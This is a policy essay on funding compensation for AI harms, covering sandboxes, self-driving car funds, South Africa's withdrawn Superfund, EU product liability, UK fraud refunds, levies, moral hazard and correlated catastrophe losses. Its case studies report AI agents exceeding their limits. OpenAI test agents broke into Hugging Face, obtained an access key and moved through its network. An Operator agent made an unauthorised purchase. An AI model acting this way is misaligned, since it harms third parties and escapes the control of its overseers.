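A state that had to pay for accidents might supervise experiments more carefully. But Tran warns of "sandbox shopping", in which companies look for the country with the loosest rules, and free accident cover would give them another reason to choose a lenient one. Tran replies that governments can deter carelessness in other ways, although sandboxes often waive the fines that normally deter it.

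The proposal addresses a possible future problem. Tran acknowledges that the analysis is mainly conceptual and that existing liability rules have not demonstrably held back AI or produced urgent cases that require reform.

### Self-driving cars

Pearl's *Compensation at the Crossroads* introduces a fund that would pay crash victims without deciding whether a self-driving car's software was at fault. Its example is a crash in Mountain View, California, in February 2016. One of Google's self-driving cars stopped behind some sandbags, then scraped the side of a bus as it pulled out to go around them. Nobody was injured. It is hard to say whether the software was at fault, because the Google employee monitoring the car had also expected the bus to slow down or stop.

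Under Pearl's 2019 proposal, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, would run the fund. A tax on the sale of every fully autonomous vehicle would pay for it. An injured person could either fill in a simple claim form and give up the right to sue, or go to court. Manufacturers that wanted protection from lawsuits would have to share data and take part in a programme to improve their designs. She sees the fund as a stopgap that would give courts time to work out how product liability law should apply to these cars.

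In *Navigating the future* (2025), Martin Totaro and Connor Raso revived the idea for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They also favour NHTSA as the administrator, but suggest that manufacturers could contribute according to how many miles their vehicles drive. This would match payments to risk better than a sales tax. If injuries cost the fund 2 cents a mile, a manufacturer would contribute $1,200 a year for a robotaxi that drives 60,000 miles and $240 for a private car that drives 12,000. A sales tax would be the same for both vehicles if they had the same price.

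Neither method rewards a manufacturer for having fewer crashes unless the rate varies with its safety record. Both proposals would require manufacturers to hand over crash data, which the fund could use to base each manufacturer's rate on its safety record if Congress allowed it.

Totaro and Raso call their proposal "just a sketch". They leave open how much the government would contribute, how the fund would value pain and suffering, and whether victims who were partly to blame would receive less. They also ask whether the fund should exclude negligent manufacturers. Somebody would then have to decide whether the manufacturer was negligent before the victim could claim, which is the dispute the fund is meant to avoid. The fund could instead pay the victim first and then recover the money from a negligent manufacturer, much as the federal oil spill fund does with polluters.

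A no-fault fund is better suited to car crashes than to most harms from AI. A crash happens at a known time and place, the car's sensors record it, and the number plate identifies the owner and the manufacturer. Doctors can assess injuries such as broken legs, and insurers have long experience of paying for them. The fund can cover any injury in a crash that involves a self-driving car, so nobody has to work out why the software acted as it did.

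A woman whose bank uses AI to reject her mortgage application is in a much weaker position. She may never learn that the bank used AI. If she does, she must show that a better system would have approved her, then put a value on the loss of the house. Suppose the software rejects 220 of 1,000 applicants, and 20 of those rejections are mistakes. Each rejected applicant has about a 9 per cent chance of being one of the 20, so, like the cancer patients at Three Mile Island, none of them could prove their case from the numbers alone. A fund that paid all 220 would mostly compensate people the bank was right to reject.

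A fund for self-driving cars would still treat similar victims differently. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car could claim without proving fault, but in many American states one hit by a human driver at the same junction would have to prove it. Congress could avoid this by covering all road accidents, though that would be a much larger reform than either proposal.

### South Africa's AI Insurance Superfund

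South Africa's government went much further in its Draft National AI Policy, published for comment on 10 April 2026. The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework* (2026) lists seven new bodies the draft proposed, including an AI ombudsperson and an AI Insurance Superfund. The Superfund would compensate people and organisations harmed by "AI-driven outcomes", particularly where it was hard to determine who was liable.

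Daily Maverick (2026) called the Superfund perhaps the draft's most anomalous proposal. Business Report (2026) quotes two experts, Thaldar and Pillay, who thought it was a significant step but listed it among four parts of the draft that needed "substantive improvements".

The phrase "AI-driven outcomes" could cover many kinds of loss, including lost jobs. *AI will cost 'ridiculous numbers of jobs', says AI policy panel chair* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that Benjamin Rosman, who leads the panel now advising the government, expects very large job losses. If 500,000 workers lost their jobs to AI and the Superfund paid each of them R50,000, it would need R25 billion. The government would probably have excluded such claims, but it would have had to write a definition that did so.

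The government chose as its model the Road Accident Fund, a public body that uses a fuel levy to compensate people injured on South Africa's roads. Claimants must prove that a driver was to blame, as Schutters (2026) explains in *Things Scopa should've made a bigger fuss over*, so it isn't a no-fault fund. It pays on behalf of the driver at fault, so victims are protected if the driver has no money, but they must still do much of the work of a lawsuit.

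That work is expensive. The fund paid R8.9 billion between April and June 2026, according to Sowetan's *Why claimants may still face RAF delays despite R8.2bn payouts* (2026). About R4.8 billion replaced lost income, and R2.2 billion covered claimants' legal costs. For every rand that claimants received for their losses, the fund spent another 33 cents on their lawyers, not counting its own staff and legal costs. This rate is well above the American vaccine programme's lifetime rate, but below its rate for fiscal 2025.

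Claimants have also requested more than R20 billion that the fund has not yet paid. Its acting chief executive told MPs that it receives as little as R1 billion in some months. At that rate, it would need 20 months to pay this backlog, even without new claims. More claims are certain, because a court ruled in May that the fund's strict paperwork rules were unlawful. By August it had received 62,000 claims on the forms at issue and expected as many as 159,000 by the end of September.

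These figures may understate the problem. Schutters reports that a change in accounting policy removed about R300 billion of liabilities from the fund's books, equal to more than eight years of payments at the early 2026 rate. The fund's audit result improved after the change, but injured people were still waiting to be paid.

In October Parliament's transport committee raised concerns about the fund's shortage of cash. The Rio Times' *South Africa Road Accident Fund Eyes US$0.18 Fuel Levy* (2026) reports that the fund wants its fuel levy raised by a third. The transport minister wants to replace the fund with a no-fault system, according to allAfrica's *Liquidity Challenges Facing the Road Accident Fund* (2026). The government was therefore trying to replace this model for road accidents at about the time it proposed copying it for AI.

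A fuel levy collects more from people who drive more, but AI has nothing as convenient to tax. A charge on computing power would be hard to collect when the computers are abroad, and a charge on South African businesses that use AI would miss a fraudster using a free model from another country. The companies that are easiest to find would end up paying for some of the worst harm, while the people who caused it would contribute nothing.

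### What became of the South African draft

The draft lasted 16 days. News24 found that its reference list cited nonexistent academic sources, and Communications Minister Solly Malatsi withdrew it on 26 April. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that AI had invented up to six of the references, and that the department suspended two officials during its investigation. A formal notice in June withdrew the policy "in its entirety", so South Africa has no Superfund and no current proposal for one.

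The government appointed Rosman's seven-member panel in May and started again. The drafting team had to give the minister a new version by 30 November, according to iAfrica's *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*. Cabinet will not consider it until about March 2027, and the public will see it only after that. Daily Maverick's *An open letter to the President* (2026) described the policy as still being redrafted on 4 December.

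The Superfund looks unlikely to return. In Rosman's view, the department itself recognised that the seven new bodies were "not particularly feasible", according to Head Topics' *Expert Panel Warns AI Will Cost Many Jobs*, a summary of van Rooyen's interview. His panel looked instead at which jobs existing bodies could take on. An existing ombudsman or regulator might be able to hear complaints about AI, but it could not pay compensation without funding. Separately, a researcher for Parliament's communications committee has proposed an AI Act that would coordinate existing regulators, according to iAfrica's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*. Its pillars do not include a compensation fund.

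### Europe's new product law

The European Union has chosen to make lawsuits easier instead of setting up a fund. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes clear that software and AI systems are products. A manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product injures someone, even if the manufacturer was careful.

Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim shows that it is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. This is less generous than a vaccine injury table, but it should help someone injured by a medical device whose software nobody can fully explain.

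The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, discrimination or damage to reputation. If a household robot breaks a man's wrist, he can claim for the injury and the wages he loses because of it. But if recruitment software wrongly rejects him for a job, he can't use the directive to claim the wages he would have earned. He may have a claim under discrimination or data protection law, but he would have to show that somebody broke those laws.

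The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped with some of these claims by making companies disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and letting courts presume, in certain cases, that a company's carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission abandoned the proposal in February 2025. Its scope had been limited from the start, since victims would generally still have had to prove that the company was at fault, but Tran treats its failure as evidence that traditional liability law doesn't suit AI.

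A 2024 proposal would have gone further by creating a compensation fund for damage caused by defective AI systems. It took up a recommendation from experts who had advised the Commission on self-driving vehicles and wanted fair and effective ways to compensate people after crashes. Such a fund could pay when the manufacturer had gone bankrupt. But if it covered only defective systems, someone would still have to decide whether the AI was defective, and accidents that happened without a defect would not be covered.

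The new directive allows such funds but does not require them. If no company can be held liable, or the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists, a member state may pay victims through a compensation scheme, preferably without using public money. A person injured by an AI product from a bankrupt start-up may therefore receive full compensation in one country and nothing in another.

People who lose money, work or reputation without a physical injury are the most likely to go uncompensated. They outnumber the physically injured in many everyday uses of AI, such as hiring, lending and content moderation. Victims may also get nothing if the AI system that harmed them worked as intended, or if an anonymous user misused a product that had no defect.

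### How Britain pays victims of deepfake fraud

Britain partly protects one of these groups, fraud victims. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment companies have had to reimburse customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money from one British account to another, up to £85,000 per claim. The scheme covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities, and neither the victim nor the bank has to establish whether the fraudster used AI.

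Suppose the father in the earlier example sends £6,000 by bank transfer after hearing what he believes is his daughter's voice. He reports the fraud to his bank, which normally has five business days to reimburse him but can take longer if it needs to investigate. It may deduct up to £100, so he gets back at least £5,900. The bank that received the money then pays his bank half of the cost. Both banks therefore have a reason to prevent fraud, his by questioning unusual payments and the receiving bank by closing accounts that criminals use.

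The father does not have to prove that either bank was careless. But a bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning without good reason, unless the customer was vulnerable to the fraud. Gross negligence is much more serious than ordinary carelessness, and falling for a convincing imitation of one's daughter does not qualify.

The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rules, reported that victims got back 86 per cent of eligible losses in the first three months of the scheme. In 2023, when reimbursement was still largely voluntary, victims recovered about two-thirds of the money they lost to this type of fraud. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the newer one leaves out losses that the scheme doesn't cover. The regulator also calculated that the £85,000 limit would be high enough for more than 99 per cent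 of cases.

The scheme works because eligibility depends on the payment rather than the technology used in the fraud. A bank transfer leaves an exact record of the amount, the time and both accounts. The fraudster may be impossible to find, but the two banks are easy to identify and can afford to pay. A fund that covered only AI-assisted fraud would have to establish, often without a recording, whether the voice on the phone was a deepfake or a human impersonator, even though the father's loss would be the same either way.

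Because it defines the event this way, the scheme also excludes payments abroad, card purchases and cryptocurrency transfers, and larger companies cannot claim. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfake versions of his colleagues. A British company of that size could not have claimed under these rules, and even £85,000 would have covered less than 0.5 per cent of the loss.

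AI developers pay nothing into the scheme, so it gives them no reason to make voice cloning harder to misuse. The banks bear the cost and can pass it on to their customers. The scheme only refunds payments, so it cannot help people who are humiliated or lose a job because of a deepfake.

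## What the funds needed in order to work, and whether AI harms supply it

This table compares the four American schemes. The COVID-19 column describes the federal programme, the CICP, and leaves out COVAX.

| | Nuclear pool | Vaccine programme | COVID-19 programme | September 11th fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Release of radioactive material from a covered reactor | Injury after a listed vaccine | Serious injury after a product covered by an emergency declaration | Death or injury in the attacks, and later illness from the dust |
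| **Claimant** | Anyone whose health, property or income suffers | The vaccinated person or their estate | The injured person or their survivors | The injured and the families of the dead |
| **Proof** | Causation and loss, and sometimes fault | Timing for injuries on the Table, causation for others | Direct causation, with "compelling" medical evidence | Presence at a site, and an injury or certified illness |
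| **Payer** | The site's insurer, then all reactor owners | A tax on each dose | Federal government | Federal government |
| **Limit** | About $16.3 billion per incident | $250,000 for pain and suffering or for a death | Nothing for pain and suffering | No overall limit at first, then a fixed budget until 2019 |
| **Right given up** | Any claim above the cap | The right to sue, on accepting an award | Almost any right to sue, before the injury happens | The right to sue, on filing a claim |

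Claimants in all four schemes must connect their loss to one named activity or event. Only the nuclear pool pays for damaged property or lost business when nobody is hurt. Each scheme also protected an industry from ruinous claims.

The schemes differ most in when people lose the right to sue. The COVID-19 programme, which gives injured people no choice, is also the least generous. This may be partly because Congress has to make an award worth accepting if people can refuse it and sue.

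### Three AI harms, step by step

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Jacobs (2026) reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that one agent obtained an access key and moved deeper into the company's network. Hugging Face then used another AI model to review more than 17,000 of the agents' actions.

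A claim for the cost of the break-in would pass most of the usual tests. The event is easy to identify, the agents' actions were recorded, and OpenAI has acknowledged that the models were its own. But the claim would fail under three of the four schemes because nobody was physically injured. Only a scheme modeled on the nuclear pool would cover it, and the developer's own insurance would probably be enough to pay it. Some security researchers blame a badly configured test environment rather than the models' independence, but under strict liability that dispute would not delay payment.

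Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, according to the Romanian news report *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, published by Playtech. He asked OpenAI to publish full records of what the agents did and to provide $100 million of computing power for research on cyber defences.

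The lawsuit came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit group that says it was not a victim. It argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court order to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). A compensation fund could not issue that order or give Delangue the records.

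The second harm is the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. In October 2024 his mother, a Florida resident, sued Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters. She alleged that months of conversations had harmed her son, that the product's design was defective and that the company had failed to warn families. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided whether these allegations were true. Haykel lists the case among several against chatbot companies.

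Here the company is known and the loss is serious enough for any of the schemes, so the claim depends on causation. It would probably fail under the COVID-19 programme's standard, since there is little scientific research on whether chatbots cause suicides. The family might also have missed the one-year deadline if the year began with the first conversation.

The vaccine programme's rules would give the family a better chance. Under *Althen*, they could rely on a credible medical theory instead of published research, and the saved conversations could be much better evidence of timing and causation than most vaccine claimants have. If the claim succeeded, the family would receive $250,000 for the death.

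The third harm is the father's loss of £6,000 to a fraudster who used a copy of his daughter's voice. Suppose the fraudster used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, and the police cannot find him. The father's claim would fail under all four American schemes, because he lost money but was not injured, and no radiation was released.

Even a fund that covered financial losses might not be able to pay him. He would have to show which company's model had produced the voice, and the model's developer would have no record of the call. If a levy on the whole industry financed the fund, he would not have to identify the model, but he would still have to prove that the fraudster had used AI. Britain's rules on bank fraud do not require that proof.

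### Events, background rates and payers

The schemes worked best when claims arose from a recognisable event, such as a vaccination or an evacuation. An unauthorised payment by an AI agent is similarly easy to check, but a chatbot's influence over several months is harder to establish, even when a death that followed has a definite date.

A fund also needs to know how common an injury would be without the product. If users suffer it at a rate of r₁ and otherwise similar people at a rate of r₀, the share of users' injuries that the product caused is:

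(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

This assumes that the product does not also prevent some of the same injuries. The share exceeds one half only when users suffer the injury at more than twice the normal rate. Below that rate, a claimant with only statistical evidence faces the same problem as the cancer patients at Three Mile Island.

Suppose 50 million people use a chatbot, and without it 14 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year, roughly the American rate. That is 7,000 suicides a year. If the chatbot increased the rate by 5 per cent, it would cause another 350, but the chance that it had caused any particular suicide would be less than 5 per cent. A fund that paid for every suicide among users would mostly pay for deaths the chatbot had not caused.

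The normal rate is also hard to estimate. People may talk to chatbots more when they are already in distress, which would make chatbots look more dangerous than they are. Some conversations may also prevent a suicide. But a transcript can show what the chatbot said and how the person replied, which gives families an advantage over those cancer patients. The fund would need the power to demand transcripts from the company.

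The third requirement is a countable set of payers. The nuclear pool has 95 reactors, and only a few companies make most vaccines. Frontier developers are also few, but many other companies build products on their models. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a South-East Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on a free model from Meta. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, that company is the obvious defendant in its own country, but Meta's responsibility is unsettled.

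Membership would probably have to be compulsory. Haykel warns that the safest developers might leave a voluntary fund to avoid paying for riskier competitors. Suppose five developers each cause $4 million of claims a year, another five each cause $16 million, and all ten contribute equally, at $10 million each. The safer five could each save $6 million a year by leaving and paying their own claims, and the other five would then have to contribute $16 million each.

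Haykel adds that nobody yet has enough data on AI injuries to set contributions or standard payments. He suggests a national system for reporting incidents and small trials of no-fault compensation, perhaps starting with AI agents that handle money. In February 2025 OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 on eggs for a journalist who had not authorised the purchase. The journalist's claim would have been easy to prove but would have cost more to process than it was worth, so Haykel would limit compensation to losses above a minimum amount.

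### What could a levy be based on?

Tran questions whether taxpayers should cover private risks from a technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly produce a public good. A levy on the industry would avoid this objection, but it needs a unit to tax. The vaccine tax works because doses are easy to count and most doses of a given vaccine carry about the same small risk.

The levy could be based on the computing power used to train a model. Only a few companies train the largest models, and they do it in big data centres, so a government could collect the levy fairly easily from those within its reach. Developers that give their models away would also pay. But a company that trained an equally dangerous model with half the computing power would pay half as much, and the developer of a small chatbot for teenagers would pay almost nothing, whatever harm the chatbot caused.

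Revenue is easier to measure, because large companies already have audited accounts. A levy of 0.1 per cent would collect $40 million from a developer with $40 billion in sales. But a company can earn a lot from safe office software and little from a free chatbot that harms people, and the developer of a free open-weight model may earn nothing from it.

A charge on each query to a model would come closest to the vaccine tax. At a hundredth of a cent each, a trillion queries would raise $100 million. Unlike vaccine doses, queries vary enormously in risk, from a request for a soup recipe to one that sets an agent to work for a day with access to a company's files. Nobody outside can count queries to a model running on someone's own computer. A charge on customers' queries also wouldn't have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents were taking part in OpenAI's own test.

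Revenue looks like the best of the three units for everyday injuries, and training computation for rare disasters. But a fund for a particular product could base its charges on a better unit than any of these. A fund for self-driving cars could charge by the mile. A fund for agents that buy things could charge 5 cents on every $100 spent, which would raise $5 million from $10 billion of purchases. The companies whose agents handled the most money would pay the most.

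### What an AI injury table could list

In the vaccine programme, the Table spares many claimants a dispute over causation. A similar table for AI might include the following injuries, with time limits chosen only as examples:

| Product | Injury | Time limit | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Physical injury in a collision | Treatment within three days | Proof that a person was driving |
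| Agent that makes payments | A payment the user had not authorised | Report within 60 days | A record of the user's approval |
| Agent with access to a company's computers | Deleted or damaged files | Within a day of the agent's access | Proof that someone else changed the files |
| Insulin pump controlled by AI | Dangerously low blood sugar | Within 12 hours of a dose | Proof that the user overrode the software |

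The table's value is limited because, for each of these injuries, the product's own records already provide much of the proof of what caused the harm. The table would save claimants from hiring an expert to explain why the software failed, which could help them a lot, but it would do little for people whose main difficulty is showing that AI harmed them at all.

The table could list depression or suicide after chatbot use only if good studies found a large increase among users. Such studies take years, and developers may replace a chatbot several times before researchers finish. Vaccines usually change much more slowly, so evidence about last year's doses still applies to this year's.

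Rejected mortgage applications and voice-cloning fraud would not fit either, because few claimants could prove that AI had caused their loss. False statements are harder to classify. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT wrongly linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. He could use the text to prove what the chatbot said, but the harm to his reputation would depend on who read it and whether they believed it.

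### Does removing lawsuits make people less careful?

If the threat of a lawsuit makes companies careful, a fund that removes that threat could lead to more injuries. The best evidence comes from American car insurance. In states with no-fault insurance, injured drivers claim from their own insurers and can usually sue the other driver only if the injury is serious enough. Sixteen states adopted this system between 1971 and 1976, and researchers have disagreed ever since about whether it led to more traffic deaths.

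Elisabeth Landes concluded in 1982 that no-fault car insurance had increased fatal accidents, especially in the states that restricted lawsuits most. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund reanalysed her results and found little evidence of an increase. They said she had overlooked other influences, such as changes in speed limits and the legal drinking age.

In *Assessment of the Effect of No-Fault Insurance*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, Gallo (1984) used a simpler method. He compared fatal accident rates in the four years before and after each of the 16 states changed its law, then made the same comparison for the other 34 states. The average changes differed by about 0.7 per cent, well within the range of chance. But his test could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 7 per cent.

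Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001) studied all the states from 1968 to 1994 and found that no-fault was associated with higher fatal accident rates. The same researchers estimated the increase at 5.5 to 9.9 per cent using data from 1982 to 1994, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication. In the raw data, no-fault states had a fatal accident rate about 15 per cent lower than the others. The increase appeared only after the researchers adjusted for differences such as speeding, alcohol, rural driving and emergency care.

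Many states had made insurance compulsory at the same time as they restricted lawsuits, which made the two effects hard to separate. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, tried to separate them using data from every state and the District of Columbia between 1970 and 1998. They estimated that the restrictions on lawsuits increased deaths by about 6 per cent, or 2,400 to 3,200 more deaths a year if the restrictions applied nationwide. When they used only a four-year window around each change in the law, the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant, though they also had much less data.

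These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Gallo's test could easily have missed a 6 per cent increase. A modest rise in deaths looks more likely than none, but its size is uncertain. Cohen and Dehejia also found that insurance itself made drivers less careful. Each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers increased deaths by about 2 per cent. Compulsory insurance for AI developers could therefore make them less careful even if people kept the right to sue.

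The effect could be larger or smaller for AI companies than for drivers. Drivers have a strong reason to be careful regardless of the law, because they could die in a crash. The managers of an AI company rarely face physical danger from its products, so money may influence them more. But they also worry about regulators and bad publicity, and lawsuits have not been much of a threat so far. Haykel reports that the makers of self-driving and driver-assistance systems avoided liability in most crash cases until August 2025, when a jury found Tesla partly liable for a death involving its Autopilot system.

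A fund could restore some of the lost incentive by charging each member according to its past claims, a practice called experience rating. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Cummins and colleagues recommended this for drivers, with much higher premiums for those with bad records.

Suppose ten AI developers share $1 billion of claims equally, paying $100 million each. One of them causes $200 million of the claims and could halve that by spending $30 million on safety. Under equal sharing, its contribution would fall by only $10 million, so it would lose money on the work. If half of each developer's contribution depended on its own claims, this developer's contribution would fall by $55 million, giving it a good reason to do the work.

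Experience rating works much less well for rare disasters. A developer with a 1 per cent chance of causing one each year has about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one for a decade. A developer with a 2 per cent annual chance still has about an 82 per cent chance, so a clean record is weak evidence of which developer is safer. The fund would have to rely on inspections instead. Even for common injuries, experience rating would give developers a reason to hide incidents. The fund would also need to establish whose system caused each injury, though it could do so after paying the victim.

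### What injured people gain and give up

For most injured people, the main benefit of a fund is a better chance of getting something. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that someone has a 24 per cent chance of winning a lawsuit and a 70 per cent chance of being paid by a fund. If the lawsuit would pay $1 million, it is worth $240,000 on average, or $160,000 after a lawyer takes a third. If the fund would pay $250,000, it is worth $175,000 on average. These averages are close, but the fund pays almost three times as often and probably much sooner. The fund is a worse choice for someone with strong evidence and a child who needs lifelong care, unless it also pays the full cost of that care.

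A fund can also treat similar victims alike when the law would not. Rabin describes a man who fell in the dark during New York's 1977 blackout. Customers of the electricity company could recover damages from it, but the courts rejected his claim because the customer was his landlord. An AI fund could pay people harmed by a chatbot whether or not they subscribed to it.

A fund will not necessarily save money. Insurance Journal reported in 2010 that, according to RAND researchers, no-fault car insurance had increased costs because medical claims rose sharply. An AI fund that paid medical bills regardless of fault could have the same problem.

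Under a no-fault fund, injured people may also lose the chance to find out what happened. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the suit against OpenAI claims the company knew its agents were out of control and failed to rein them in. A court can demand documents and question witnesses about that allegation, but an official who only has to decide whether an injury qualifies for payment has no reason to investigate it.

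The courts do not always provide answers either, because companies can settle before trial, as Character.AI did. A fund could require developers to hand over records of every compensated incident, and it could publish what investigators learn from them. The law could bar only claims for compensation, leaving groups free to ask a court to stop dangerous conduct.

Injured people also lose any say in the terms. Delangue could make public demands of OpenAI because he runs a well-known company, but most injured people don't have that influence. Giving them seats on the body that sets payments would help. So would letting them see their awards before they give up the right to sue, as the vaccine programme does.

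## Losses that are correlated, worldwide or final

All the funds described so far relied on money from people the accident had not harmed. Owners of undamaged reactors, buyers of vaccines and taxpayers far from Manhattan still had incomes and could pay the injured. An AI disaster might also harm the people who pay into the fund, injure people in countries that have no claim on it, or kill everyone who could make a claim.

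### Why shared risks weaken a pool

A pool makes losses more predictable if its members have their accidents independently. Suppose there are n members, and each one's losses have variance σ², a measure of how far they swing around their average. Let ρ be the correlation between any two members' losses. The variance of the average loss per member is then:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The variance of the average loss in a pool of n members is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by n². If the losses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the variance falls to σ²/n. If they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), all the members suffer at once and the variance stays at σ², so pooling does not reduce it.

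The table gives the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, for a pool the size of the nuclear one and for a pool of five AI developers. The values of ρ are illustrations, not estimates.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 members | 0.10σ | 0.55σ |
| 5 members | 0.45σ | 0.66σ |

The large pool removes about 90 per cent of the uncertainty that a member would face alone if losses are independent, but only 45 per cent if the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.3. Recruiting more members would hardly help, because the standard deviation of each member's share cannot fall below √ρ × σ, or about 0.55σ, where σ is the standard deviation a member would face alone. The five developers could remove 55 per cent of their uncertainty if their losses were independent, and only 34 per cent if ρ were 0.3.

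For rare disasters, whether the risks are correlated can decide whether victims get paid. If each of five developers has a 2 per cent chance every year of causing $50 billion of damage, the expected cost is $5 billion a year whether or not the risks are related. If they are independent, two or more disasters will fall in the same year only about once in 260 years, so a pool holding $50 billion could nearly always pay in full. If all five models share a flaw and fail together, the pool will owe $250 billion about once in 50 years and could pay only a fifth of it.

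AI systems have a lot in common. As Tran explains, an error in a base model can spread to every adapted version and every application that companies build on it. A hospital's triage tool, a bank's fraud filter and a port's scheduling software could therefore fail for the same reason. Faulty outputs can also enter the training data of later models, including those of other developers. Competing companies may also rely on the same cloud provider.

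The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) illustrates how much insurers can lose when a shared supplier fails. The Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, combined with a cyberattack on the cloud services that depended on them. The insurers expected to pay about $1.6 billion for property damage and injured workers, and eight times as much, $12.9 billion, for cyber losses.

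Cyber insurers could not survive if many of their customers claimed at once. In 2024 the insurers that reported to the Treasury collected $4.8 billion in cyber premiums and promised up to $1.94 trillion of cover. If one event led to claims for 5 per cent of that cover, they would owe $97 billion, or about 20 years of premiums.

### When the payers suffer too

An accident can also reduce the income of companies that did nothing wrong, as happened to Japan's electricity companies after Fukushima. If one model caused a disaster, regulators might suspend similar models, and customers might stop using AI products altogether. Developers would owe retrospective premiums just as their sales fell and investors became reluctant to lend.

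They would also have other bills to pay. According to the opinion piece in Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of it, or some $41 billion a year on average. A developer with such obligations could struggle to pay for a competitor's accident even if its own models were safe. If it went bankrupt, its suppliers might compete with the victims for its remaining assets.

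Collecting money in advance would avoid some of this trouble, provided the fund did not invest it in technology shares. The catastrophe bonds that AI Frontiers proposes would also help, because investors hand over their money before the disaster. But hurricane bonds appeal to investors partly because a hurricane rarely moves the whole stock market. An AI disaster might well do so, and investors would then lose money on both the bonds and their other investments. They would probably demand much higher interest for that risk.

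### The price of a million deaths

The first September 11th fund awarded an average of $2.08 million for each death. At that rate, the cost of a larger disaster grows quickly:

| Deaths | Cost at $2.08 million each | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2.1 billion | 13 per cent of the nuclear pool |
| 100,000 | $208 billion | 13 times the nuclear pool |
| 1 million | $2.08 trillion | 128 times the nuclear pool |
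| 50 million | $104 trillion | About a year of world output |

The total depends heavily on where people die. COVAX would have valued a million deaths in India at about $25 billion, just over 1 per cent of the American figure. The table also leaves out injuries, damaged property and lost business.

A rich country could probably pay for a million deaths if its economy still worked. Congress provided more than $4 trillion for COVID-19 relief. No industry pool like the one Congress created for nuclear reactors could raise nearly that much, but a government can borrow from people who have not been harmed and repay them over decades.

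Compensating victims from a shared fund stops working as losses approach the size of the world economy. In a group of 100 people who each produce $10,000 a year, if one can no longer work, the other 99 can replace his income by giving up about $101 each. If 50 can no longer work, sharing the remaining output equally gives everyone $5,000, so nobody is fully compensated. If all 100 lose half their income, a fund can only move money from one victim to another. A single country could borrow from abroad, but the world as a whole has no outside lender.

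Shifting losses from some people to others can still do a lot of good. A payment of $1,000 helps someone who has lost everything more than someone who has lost a tenth of their income, and it might keep the poorer person alive. But this is relief for the worst off, and a government would run it very differently from a fund that promises to compensate each person's loss in full. After a worldwide disaster, stored food, medicines and spare equipment might be worth more than the money in a fund.

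### The terrorism backstop

Congress has already created a backstop for terrorism losses, which insurers did not want to cover. Before the September 11 attacks, American commercial property and liability policies generally did not exclude terrorism. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and insurers then began to exclude terrorism, much as they are now starting to exclude AI. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover, which businesses can decline, and promises federal help with large losses.

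The government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies an act of terrorism and insured losses for the year exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance the Act covers. The government then pays 80 per cent of the insurer's remaining losses. An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $700 million in terrorism losses would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the other $500 million, or $300 million in total. The government would pay the remaining $400 million.

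Taxpayers should get this money back after all but the largest attacks. If the industry's own payments fall below a threshold ($58.7 billion for 2026), the Treasury must recover 140 per cent of what it spends on losses up to that threshold. It collects this through a surcharge on commercial policies, including those of businesses that bought no terrorism cover. In the Ashburn exercise, the government would have paid about $4.8 billion of the $14.6 billion total and then collected about $6.8 billion.

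The programme covers insured losses up to $100 billion a year. Above that, neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles pay any more. An attack that caused $150 billion of insured losses would leave policyholders to bear $50 billion, unless Congress decided to help. Over the 23 years to the end of 2025, insurers earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums, not counting companies' in-house insurers. That would not cover the losses from one year at the cap.

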